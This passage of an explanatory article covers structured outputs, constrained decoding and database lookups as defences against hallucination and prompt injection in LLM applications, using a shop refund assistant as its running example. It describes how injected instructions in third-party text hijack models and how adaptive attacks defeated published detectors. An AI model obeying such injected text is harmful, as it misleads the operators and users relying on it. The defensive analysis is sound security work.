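# Structured outputs and database checks as defences against hallucination and misuse of language models

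## How an answer is forced into a schema and checked against a database

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People used to be the main readers of that text, but other programs increasingly read it and act on it, for example by changing a booking, closing a support ticket or paying out money. A wrong answer can then do harm before anyone has seen it, which makes two known weaknesses of language models, hallucination and prompt injection, more serious. A model hallucinates when it produces statements that read like fact but are false or have no support in the material it had. Fabrication here means hallucinating a specific value or reference, such as an invoice number that doesn't exist. In prompt injection, someone diverts a model from its task by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email or a web page.

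Developers restrict a model's answers in two ways to defend against hallucination and misuse. They can make the answer fit a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. The result is called a structured output. They can also run a database check, which looks up a claim or identifier from the answer in a record the model does not control, and blocks or flags the answer if the lookup fails. Both restrictions limit what a bad answer can do, but neither improves the model's knowledge or judgement.

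### One refund request, from message to payment

Take a shop whose assistant handles refunds. A customer logs in and writes that the kettle from order 482913 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The shop's program assembles a prompt from its own instructions, the refund policy, her message and the courier's delivery note. With the prompt it sends a schema in JSON Schema, the usual language for describing data in the JSON format:

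```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["refund", "decline", "escalate"]},
    "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$"},
    "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50000}
  },
  "required": ["decision", "order_number", "amount_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The decision must come from a fixed list of values (an enum). The order number must be exactly six digits, and the amount must be a whole number of cents up to $500. The last line forbids extra fields. The schema has no free-text fields, which accept any string and so can carry instructions, secrets or links. The shop writes its reply to the customer from a template.

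The model usually sees the field names in a schema, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats their wording as another way of instructing the model.

The model's server now generates an answer under the schema:

```json
{"decision": "refund", "order_number": "482913", "amount_cents": 6400}
```

Before the shop's program parses this, it has to check why generation stopped. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives two stop reasons that mean the answer may not fit the schema. Either the model refused the request on safety grounds, or it hit the limit on output length before finishing. A refusal still arrives with the status code for a successful call, so a program that checks only the status code will miss it.

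The domain verifier, which is ordinary code, then tests the schema-valid answer against the shop's rules and catalogue. Next, the program queries the order database with two keys, the order number from the answer and the account number from the customer's login session. The account number never passes through the model, so nothing the customer or the courier writes can alter it. The database shows one kettle, priced at $64.00, delivered nine days ago and not previously refunded, so the program pays the refund. If the database had returned no row or been down, the program should have failed closed, meaning it should have refused or asked for clarification.

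### What happens at each token

The schema does its work during generation, through a technique with the name constrained decoding. At every step a language model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which runs to 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3. Ordinarily a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities and the server draws the next token from them. Constrained decoding puts a parser in between. The parser tracks the text so far and works out which tokens keep a valid answer within reach. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of valid tokens as

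$$c(x) = \{\, v \in V : \text{there is a } y \text{ such that } xvy \in L \,\}$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $V$ the vocabulary, $L$ the set of all strings that satisfy the schema, and $y$ any continuation. The definition looks ahead. A token passes only if some complete valid answer can still follow it. After `"order_number": "4829` the token `13` passes and the token `134` does not, because no seven-digit string can match the pattern.

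The engine, the software that applies the schema, then sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, softmax gives those tokens no probability at all:

$$p'(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{u \in c(x)} e^{\ell_u}} \ \text{ if } v \in c(x), \qquad p'(v \mid x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the score of token $v$. The denominator sums over valid tokens only, which renormalises their probabilities so that they add up to one again and keep their ratios to each other.

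Suppose the text so far is `{"decision": "` and only three tokens have any appreciable probability.

| Token | Score | Probability before the mask | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `approve` | 1.79 | 0.60 | 0 |
| `refund` | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `decline` | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The word "approve" is not in the enum, so the mask removes it, and the engine divides the probabilities of the other two by 0.40. To the shop, "approve" and "refund" would have meant the same thing, so the model put 90% of its probability on paying the customer before the mask and 75% after it. The mask works on spelling, so the lost probability is split among the remaining tokens in proportion to what they already had, whatever the removed token meant. How much such shifts reduce accuracy is disputed.

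The parser's job is harder for some schemas than for others. In an article on the JSON Schema website (2025), .txt, a company that sells an engine, sorts schema features by difficulty. Types, enums and simple patterns need only a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Nested objects need a stack to track which brackets are open. A rule that all items in a list must differ requires storing every item so far, and if/then rules change the schema according to what the model has already written. According to .txt, no engine enforced either of these two kinds of rule during generation as of December 2025.

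Slowness used to be a reason not to constrain generation, since a naive engine calls the parser once per vocabulary token at every step. The open-source engine XGrammar sorts most tokens in advance into always valid and always invalid for a given parser state, and checks only the rest during generation. Li and colleagues compute the whole mask of allowed tokens with a single check per step, up to 30 times faster than earlier methods on JSON, with throughput close to that of unconstrained generation.

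### Asking for JSON in the prompt

The older alternative is to describe the format in the prompt without enforcing it. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested this on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. He put the schema in the prompt, validated each answer and, after a failure, sent back the error message and allowed up to three retries. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. This is not the failure rate for first tries, because the total includes retries, which happened only after a failure. His schemas also set tight limits on field length, which models often exceeded.

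The most common fault was that the model wrapped its JSON in the backticks that mark code in a chat window. When Verma stripped the wrapping from those 681 answers, only 48% passed. The rest had a second fault, mostly an overlong field, which did not appear in the parser's error message. Some failures were almost reasonable. One model was asked for an identifier starting with a letter, for something whose name was a street address, and returned `888_7th_avenue`.

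JSON mode is a middle option between prompting for a format and enforcing a full schema. It guarantees JSON that parses but not any particular fields. OpenAI offered it first and added schema enforcement in August 2024, according to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 and general release in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Willison, called failures under schema enforcement "rarer but more catastrophic" because a confused model can loop, printing text that stays technically valid.

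Prompting with validation afterwards works better than its reputation suggests, though. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a 2025 study of 9,558 real-world schemas, fed validation errors back to the model and got valid answers on 95% of the schemas, while some popular constrained-decoding engines managed as little as 50%. The retries typically added one to three seconds per schema. The two methods offer much the same safety if the program discards any answer that is still invalid after the last try, because the next program in the chain then receives only valid answers.

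### Engines differ in what they enforce

"Supports JSON Schema" can mean very different things. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six engines, as they stood in early 2025, on about 10,000 schemas from real software. The first column below counts the schemas for which an engine nominally supported every feature. The other columns give the share of schemas for which the engine actually produced a valid answer, for simple function calls and for two sets of schemas from GitHub.

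| Engine | Supported on paper (of 10,206) | Function calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 7,100 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| llama.cpp | 6,727 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Outlines | 6,081 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| XGrammar | 5,401 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 3,403 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3,401 | 0.86 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Prompt only | – | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

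The open-source engines all ran on the same small Llama model, while the two commercial ones ran on their makers' own models, so comparisons between the two groups are rough. The benchmark is also in the code repository of the Guidance project, whose engine performed best.

The low commercial scores are less worrying than they look. OpenAI's service rejected 91% of the hard schemas at the outset, but all its answers for the remaining 9% were valid. XGrammar accepted 69% of the hard schemas and produced valid answers for 28%. Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained if it allows answers that the schema forbids, and over-constrained if it blocks answers that the schema allows. In the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 feature categories and failed to compile a schema in only 3. Guidance was under-constrained in 1 and failed to compile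 in 25. For the refund assistant, an engine that accepts `"maximum": 50000` and silently ignores it is much worse than a compile error, which the developer would see on the first day.

According to the feature checklist in *JSONSchemaBench*, three of the six engines (Guidance, llama.cpp and XGrammar) could have enforced the whole refund schema in early 2025. OpenAI's could not, because it did not support patterns or number ranges. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, lists both as supported, except on fine-tuned models. Anthropic's service accepts the enum and simple patterns but returns an error for `minimum` and `maximum`, so the shop's own code has to enforce the $500 ceiling. The service also does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, so "store credit" could come back as "store Credit". A program that requires an exact match would then run its default branch, so that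 branch should not pay the refund.

Newer engines mainly improve speed and support for tools, the outside functions that a model can call. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it emits the tag that opens a tool call, then switches to that tool's grammar. It cut compilation time for such workloads from over a second to about ten milliseconds.

Coverage has changed less evenly. XGrammar still failed to compile 53 of the 851 test schemas in *STAGE* (2026), a benchmark for turning source text into JSON. Picard's undated *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* tested 2026 versions of three engines token by token on 5,047 schemas. XGrammar wrongly allowed 3.4 million tokens. The engine inside Guidance wrongly allowed only 429 but wrongly blocked 1.5 million. dotjson made no provable error of either kind. However, Picard works for .txt,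 which sells dotjson, and the company decided which disagreements between engines were deliberate design choices and excluded them, including 3.4 million for dotjson. The method also cannot detect mistakes that all three engines share. For these reasons, dotjson's score of zero errors deserves little weight. The figure for XGrammar is more believable, because it matches what *JSONSchemaBench* found with an older version. A simple precaution is to run an ordinary validator over every answer, even when the provider guarantees the schema.

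### Valid, permitted, true

Even a perfect engine would ensure only that an answer has a valid shape. It would not ensure that the content obeys the shop's rules or that the claims in it are true. Suppose one rule is that refunds above $200 must be referred to a member of staff. All three answers below fit the schema.

| Answer | Valid shape | Obeys the rules | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund, order 482913, 6,400 cents | yes | yes | yes |
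| refund, order 517060, 46,000 cents | yes | no: above $200, so it should say "escalate" | yes: a $460 coffee machine, bought by this customer and broken |
| refund, order 482931, 6,400 cents | yes | yes | no: two digits have changed places and no such order exists |

The domain verifier stops the second answer and the database check stops the third, but a mask stops neither. Developers could write the $200 rule into the schema as an if/then condition, but engines generally do not enforce such conditions while generating. Verma points out that developers write validators in code to check that an answer's parts agree with each other, or that a value belongs to a known set, and that these validators have no counterpart in JSON Schema.

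Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small open models with and without constraints. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of their answers fitted the schema. With constraints, all did. Some content also improved, as two models that had written prices as text now wrote them as numbers, and the numbers were right. Other errors remained. When a task called for a web search followed by an email, the smallest model produced only the search, which was valid because the schema required at least one call. A second model made both calls with constraints, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." There were only 14 tasks, so a rise from 78.6% to 100% represents three tasks and the percentages are imprecise, but the email still shows that a valid answer can be useless. Larger evaluations such as *The Structured Output Benchmark*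 (2026) now score the accuracy of values separately from compliance with the schema.

A shop can move part of the database check into the schema by fetching the customer's order numbers before generation and listing them as an enum. The mask then makes an invented order number impossible. OpenAI allows 1,000 enum values per schema, which is plenty for one customer's orders but far too few for all of the shop's. The list also needs a value for messages that concern none of the customer's orders, because otherwise the model must pick one anyway.

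The database does not fully support the "true" in the first row of the table. The record shows that she bought a kettle and received it, but has no entry for whether the kettle was cracked.

### Who might attack the assistant

The faults described so far are accidental, but four kinds of adversary might cause them on purpose. Each controls a different part of the process.

The user writes the message, so she can lie about the kettle or give the model instructions instead of a complaint. She can access only her own orders as long as the program takes the account number from her login session.

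The assistant may also read text written by someone other than a customer, such as whoever fills in the courier's delivery note in this shop. That person could hijack the model by putting instructions in the note, which is called prompt injection. The schema prevents a hijacked model from outputting a link or a paragraph of someone's personal data, but the model can still output "refund". It can also leak some information, in a calculable amount, through as few as six digits.

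Someone who can write to the database, such as a warehouse employee or an outside seller who edits the records of his own sales, can defeat the check by entering a false order. The lookup then succeeds, and the program treats the false claim as confirmed.

The remaining adversary can choose the schema. A service that accepts schemas from its clients faces this adversary, but the refund assistant does not, because the shop's developers wrote its schema. Whoever writes the schema decides which answers the model can give and can also instruct the model through the wording of the field names, so operators should write the schema themselves.

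## The view that a narrow output type is a security boundary

The refund assistant's model reads the courier's delivery note, which may contain hidden instructions. Some security researchers would restrict the type of value that a model can pass on after reading untrusted text. It could pass on a number, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list, but never text it wrote itself. An instruction needs words, and none of these types can carry words that an attacker chose. If the researchers are right, a schema can form a boundary that no injected instruction crosses, however persuasive it is and whichever model reads it.

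### Why filters and training do not settle the matter

The argument starts from the fact that language models don't separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data, so the database engine never executes what a visitor typed. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of tokens and predicts the next token, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

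Developers have tried to teach models the difference anyway. Some use a detector, a classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions, and some fine-tune the model itself to ignore them. Both methods learn from examples of attacks, so an attacker can look for a text unlike the examples. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) searched for such texts against 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden content out of a model. In their automated attacks, a language model typically suggests attack texts, the attacker scores each one, and the scores guide the next suggestions. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

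Three of the 12 defences work through the prompt alone. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are aimed mainly at prompt injection. Spotlighting marks off the untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's steps as a credential check the agent had to complete before continuing the user's task, so repeating that task was no defence.

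Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not examine how cheaply an ordinary criminal could do the same, so their figures do not predict how often these defences fail in use. The figures do show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of security. In a July 2025 account of its own defences, Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack even though the model remains unpredictable. It prefers deterministic defences where it can get them. Researchers who favour narrow output types believe that these types are a deterministic defence.

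### From two models to a ranking of types

The idea began as an exception to a rule in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them. If the user wants a summary of her latest email, the controller fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it, and stores the summary in a variable. The rule is that the privileged model never reads the quarantined model's output, so it receives only the variable's name. It can still have the controller display the summary.

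Willison's rule was that unfiltered output from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one. He allowed an exception when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on. He called the proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes an assistant complicated to build and because a single mistake that lets text through removes the protection.

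Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) developed the pattern further. It turns the user's request into a program and checks at each step that data goes only where it should, which in Willison's view repaired a flaw in his design. But a program written before the untrusted material is read suits only some tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data dependent if the right actions depend on what the tools return, as in "Do whatever is due today on my to-do list". For such tasks the model that acts has to learn something about the text, so the exception for fixed categories matters.

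Their planner, FIDES, is the part of an agent that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Labels spread: once an untrusted email enters the conversation, whatever the model produces afterwards counts as untrusted too, and a policy can block any consequential action that rests on it. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables. When the planner needs to know something about a hidden text, it can put a question to a quarantined model together with a schema, which constrained decoding enforces. The type of the answer then becomes part of its label. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry:

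$$\text{bool} \;\sqsubseteq\; \text{enum}[\text{"a"}, \text{"b"}, \text{"c"}] \;\sqsubseteq\; \text{string}$$

A Boolean has two possible values, this enum has three, and a string has no limit. When two pieces of data combine, the result takes the lowest type in the ranking that covers both, so a Boolean combined with a string counts as a string. FIDES combines security labels the same way, so trusted data combined with untrusted data counts as untrusted.

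A policy can then refuse an untrusted string but accept an untrusted Boolean, since a Boolean gives the attacker only one bit of influence. The shop could ask whether the courier's note records damage and let the answer affect the refund. However, the rule for combining types labels a combination of two Booleans as Boolean, so twenty yes-or-no answers about the same note can carry twenty bits under a Boolean label. A policy that relies on the one-bit limit would have to count the questions separately.

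With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Under the same strict enforcement, it also completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's o1 model. These results are good evidence for labels and variables but not for narrow types. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that the evaluation never used FIDES's option of accepting an untrusted value because of its type.

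Garby and colleagues also object that a reviewer who looks at a run of FIDES cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak. Their own small programming language for agents, LLMbda, makes every exception explicit. A program relabels untrusted data as trusted only through a command named `endorse`, and a bounded version of the command accepts only values from a fixed list. Translated into Python style and applied to the courier's note, it looks like this:

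```python
ALLOWED = ["damaged", "intact", "not stated"]

def bounded_endorse(value):
    copy = endorse(value)     # a copy, relabelled as trusted
    if copy in ALLOWED:
        return copy           # on the list: trusted from here on
    return value              # off the list: still untrusted
```

The program endorses a copy of the value, relabelling it as trusted, before checking it against the list. If it tested the untrusted value instead, the result would be untrusted, and so would anything that depended on it, including the endorsement. The program releases the relabelled copy only if it is on the list. Any other value keeps its old label, and a tool that requires trusted input will reject it.

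With a list of $n$ values, each endorsement gives the attacker at most $\log_2 n$ bits of choice. Garby and colleagues argue for this limit informally and leave the formal proof to future work. They did prove, using the proof checker Lean, that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secret data, except for what an observer might infer from whether the program finishes.

A fixed list cannot cover some tasks. Their banking agent must sometimes take an account number and an amount from an untrusted file, and no short list contains those, so it uses the unrestricted `endorse`. Without any endorsement, the agent completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another. With endorsement, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file that the attacker had rewritten.

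The refund assistant has the same problem with its order number and amount. The shop can reduce it by offering only the customer's own orders as an enum and taking the price from the database, so that no model needs to supply an amount. This enum is still weaker than the fixed list that Garby and colleagues require, because the program builds a new one for each request.

A person can also endorse untrusted data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a planner named Prudentia can ask the user to approve an untrusted email once and then carry out ten sub-tasks from it without interruption. A person can judge free text, which a type rule cannot, but Willison warned in 2023 that users soon click "OK" on everything.

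### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built the exception into three agents and measured its drawbacks. In each agent, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in a handoff, a structured output that the privileged model then reads. Every field in the handoff must have one of four types.

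| Type | What it holds | Why it should be safe |
|---|---|---|
| int | a whole number | a number contains no words |
| float | a decimal number | the same |
| bool | true or false | equivalent to the numbers 0 and 1 |
| enum | one string from a fixed list | the developer has vetted every string on it |

A handoff can combine several such fields in objects and arrays, but arrays need a small maximum length. A long list of numbers could spell out a sentence in character codes, which a capable model might decode and obey. Jacob and colleagues do not say how small the maximum should be. Their definition also puts no range on integers, although a single 300-digit integer can encode a short message as well as a list can. Developers who adopt the four types should therefore limit the size of numbers too, and enforce the limit in their own code where the provider's schema feature does not support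 it.

Free text can still travel in an opaque variable, which the privileged model can use but not read. The privileged model can send anything to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model doesn't control which actions the agent takes. An attacker who hijacks the quarantined model can influence only the data it passes on. If a handoff has no fields, the design is the same as Willison's without the exception.

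The provider's structured-output feature enforces the types, but some engines let forbidden values through, so the program should also validate each handoff before the privileged model reads it.

**The shopping agent** buys products in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million real product listings. WebShop has no customer reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. These reviews are the untrusted text. The quarantined model turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, which rate how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. It also receives the rest of the item page as ordinary text. In a real marketplace the seller writes the product description, so a dishonest seller could put an injection there and bypass the boundary.

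The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the thread and returns an array of proposed times, each from an enum of predefined slots, and a description of the meeting as an opaque variable. The privileged model compares the times with the user's calendar and decides whether to propose others or finish. A separate model, which has no contact with the quarantined one, drafts the emails. The description comes from the other party, and the program copies it into the calendar when the parties agree. The privileged model can read the calendar, so an injection in the description could reach it the next time the user schedules something, unless the program keeps treating the description as untrusted.

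**The bug-fixing agent** repairs software from reports that anyone can post. Its quarantined model can run shell commands to explore the code, but the repair happens later, on a fresh copy. This agent has the most elaborate handoff. One enum gives the category of the bug, from a list of about fifty, and another gives the expected size of the fix. An array lists suspicious regions of code, each with a file number, first line, last line and role, such as "suspected to contain the bug". The file number refers to a sorted list of the files, so the untrusted side doesn't even supply file names.

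A planning model, which sees the handoff and a clean copy of the code but not the report, writes three repair plans in plain language. A judge model that has seen the report picks one and returns only its number. The privileged model then carries out that plan. The plans can be free text because the planning model never read anything an attacker wrote.

### What the three agents achieved

| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed handoff | Task success, undefended | Task success, typed handoff |
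|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Task success refers to runs without an attack. In the shopping test, an attack succeeded if the agent visited the page of a product it would normally have chosen and then chose another. In the calendar test, the attacker wanted private details of the user's events, so Jacob and colleagues searched the agent's emails for a marker phrase planted in every event. In the bug-fixing test, an attack succeeded if the agent created a file unrelated to the bug.

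Each test used one fixed injection text, placed in a review, an email reply or a bug report. The shopping text, for instance, warned in capitals that the product was a banned substance. A zero attack success rate against a fixed text is weak evidence on its own, since most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored near zero on such tests. The experiment mainly confirms that the agents work as designed, and the case for typed handoffs rests on that design. The request to create a file fails however it is worded, because the handoff has nowhere to put it.

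The shopping result is an exception, because that attacker wanted to stop a sale, and a valid low review score could do that. If the injection had caused the quarantined model to report a support score of 0, the score would have passed the type check. Using the median protects the product here, because one extreme score among several hardly changes the median. Someone who wrote most of the reviews could still succeed, but Jacob and colleagues did not test that.

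The defended agent succeeded at three more purchases out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100, which are gains too small to matter. It did much worse at bug fixing, where it repaired 81 of 180 bugs and the undefended agent repaired 123.

The results differ because the two jobs need different amounts of the text. Scheduling a meeting requires only the times that suit the other person, and a list of slots contains all of them. A bug report explains in prose what the software does, what it should do instead and how to reproduce the fault. The handoff keeps the place and the category but loses the explanation, and Jacob and colleagues also attribute the drop to this loss. They add that 45.0% is still useful, close to the 48.0% that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored without any defence, and they expect stronger models to narrow the gap.

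The shopping experiment is probably weak evidence about how much a narrow type hurts an agent's performance. WebShop already rewarded agents for buying a product with the requested attributes at the requested price before anyone added reviews, so an agent that ignored the reviews might have scored just as well. The calendar agent is better evidence that a narrow type can preserve what a task needs, though the task was easy and the people in it were simulated.

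### The cost of designing and running a boundary

Someone has to decide in advance what the acting model will need to know. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bugs for development and did considerable testing on them before settling on the bug-fixing handoff, which still lost a third of the repairs. They name automatic schema design as future work. Deciding what to include in the courier's note takes minutes because the shop has only a few questions about a parcel, but there is no such short list for an agent that handles whatever its user asks for.

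Some of the same researchers have since moved away from strict types. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, argue that rigid interfaces between models prevent too many tasks from being completed and require too much engineering. Their system also has two models. The Explore Agent reads everything but cannot act, so it guides a Safe Agent, which acts without ever seeing the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews what the Safe Agent has done so far and can send it a short plain-language hint about what to do next. The hint can be short because the two models already share most of the context. The program truncates or blocks hints above a set length, and a detector screens the rest. Hu and colleagues report both resistance to injection and high task success on software repair and AgentDojo.

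This gives up the guarantee, because Twin Agent's security depends on a detector of the kind that adaptive attackers have beaten before, and on the assumption that short injections rarely work on the strongest current models, which Hu and colleagues base on their own observations. An attacker who finds a working short injection can defeat it, whereas a Boolean cannot carry a command however the injection is worded. The limit also applies to each hint rather than to the whole task, and a long repair may involve many hints. A developer fixing bugs may still prefer this trade-off to losing a third of the repairs, but a shop that pays out money based on three or four facts has no reason to accept it.

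Jacob and colleagues also acknowledge that using at least two models adds overhead that some applications could not tolerate, but they do not measure it. The overhead must vary a great deal between their agents. The bug fixer needs a full investigation by the quarantined model, three planning runs, a judge and then the repair. The refund assistant would need one extra call to read a delivery note of a few lines.

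### What official guidance recommends

In its developer guide *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI recommends defining structured outputs between the steps of a workflow, so that attackers lose the free-form channels through which they could smuggle instructions or data. It tells developers to extract only specific fields from outside material and never to let untrusted data drive an agent's behaviour directly. OpenAI also says that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk, and recommends that users keep approving tool calls.

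OpenAI's advice is looser than the four types. Its examples of structure are enums, fixed schemas, required field names and validated JSON, and only the enum is narrow in itself. A fixed schema with a `summary` field that accepts any string would follow the advice and still let an injection through to the next model. Developers who want the protection that Jacob and colleagues describe also have to remove every free-text field that the acting model can read.

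Neither of the other two bodies prescribes typed outputs. Microsoft lists FIDES among the research behind its next generation of defences. The deterministic measures it describes as already in use are access controls and the blocking of known leaks, such as images whose web addresses contain stolen data. David C urges designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and refers them to CaMeL and later work on design patterns. He also passes on a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under that rule, a model that has read the courier's note may not issue refunds, because the courier cannot issue them. A typed handoff makes the rule workable because the model that can issue refunds never reads the note.

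### A valid value can still be false

A narrow output type does not prevent misinformation, which Jacob and colleagues list among their limitations and exclude from their definition of prompt injection. An attacker can induce the quarantined model to fill the handoff with misleading values of the right type, and the privileged model will act on them. For example, a bug report might lead the quarantined model to mark a working password check as the faulty region. The agent might then weaken the check while trying to repair it, even though no instruction crossed the boundary.

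In the shop example, a courier's note could contain a hidden command to answer "damaged", or it could falsely state that the box was crushed. Researchers can reasonably call the first an injection and the second a deception, but both produce the same enum value and the same refund, so the shop loses $64.00 either way.

Defenders of narrow types can reasonably reply that a field with three possible values can mislead the acting model in at most three ways, and that a developer can consider the worst result of each before launch. Nobody can do that for a paragraph of free text. How reassuring this is depends on how the system uses the value. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an agent takes a category from an untrusted email and uses it as the subject line of its reply, so a wrong category does little harm. A wrong value does more harm when it triggers a payment, as "damaged" does.

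Willison, Costa and colleagues, and Jacob and colleagues all treat the user as trusted and worry about text from third parties. A shop with a refund assistant cannot trust the user, since the customer gains from a false claim and may write instructions into her own message. Her message therefore belongs behind the boundary along with the courier's note. The part of the system that acts would then receive only a few typed facts, such as whether the customer claims damage, whether the courier recorded any and which order is involved. Ordinary code can apply the refund policy to these facts, so the shop may not need a privileged model. But the only evidence that the kettle arrived broken would still be what the customer and the courier said.

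## The view that claims should be checked against an outside record

People who favour database checks want a program to consult an outside record before acting on a model's answer, however confident the answer sounds. Many of the statements that models produce can be checked this way, because somebody maintains a record of the papers they cite or of the statistics they give for a place and year. Similarly, a shop's database shows whether order 482913 exists, who placed it and what she paid, although the shop has no record of whether the kettle she ordered was cracked.

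Researchers have studied such checks mostly on scholarly references. The reason, according to Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) in *Phantom References*, is that a reference either leads to a real work with compatible authors or does not, while judging a technical statement often takes an expert.

### Why a model's own judgement is not enough

A model learns to produce likely text, and a false reference can look as likely as a true one. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), later training on human feedback can make this worse, because it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed answers.

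How accurately a model remembers a work depends heavily on how well known the work is. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated 100 references in computer science. The model reproduced the references for papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word, but mostly hallucinated those for papers with fewer than about 100. Across several such studies, models were best at titles and worst at DOIs (digital object identifiers), the registered codes that each lead to a single publication and would make a lookup easiest.

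Models are also unreliable when they only have to judge a reference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well twelve models could sort 1,119 real and false references without a database. The models wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the real ones. The most lenient, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed more than half of the false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the false ones but flagged 16% of the real ones. Most models did much worse on papers newer than their training data, and GPT-5.1's rate of false alarms rose from 41% to 76%. All of these models have successors, which may recall more, but no model can recall a paper published after its training or an order that a customer placed this morning.

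*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 references from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models agreed on a reference. Developers could use agreement as a simple filter where no index exists, although it probably favours famous papers, which several models have memorised, and it can't help the shop.

### A lookup, step by step

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found the reference below in a 2025 conference paper on computing education. The reference has the title of a real paper whose first author is Denny. The right-hand column follows the entry for that paper in *Integrating Natural Language Prompting Tasks in Introductory Programming Courses* (2024).

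| Field | Reference as printed | Real publication |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Conversing with Copilot: Exploring Prompt Engineering for Solving CS1 Problems Using Natural Language | the same |
| Authors | Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil, Andrew Petersen | Paul Denny, Viraj Kumar, Nasser Giacaman |
| Year | 2024 | 2023 |
| Conference | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2024 | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2023 |
| Pages | none given | 1136–1142 |

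A program that checks a reference written as a line of text first has to extract its parts. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that does this with fixed rules and calls a language model only if the rules fail. A developer can avoid this step by having the model that generates the references write them as structured outputs, with a separate field for each part.

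The program then normalises the fields, which means removing unimportant differences in capitalisation, punctuation and typesetting commands. For an order number, it might delete a space or a leading "#".

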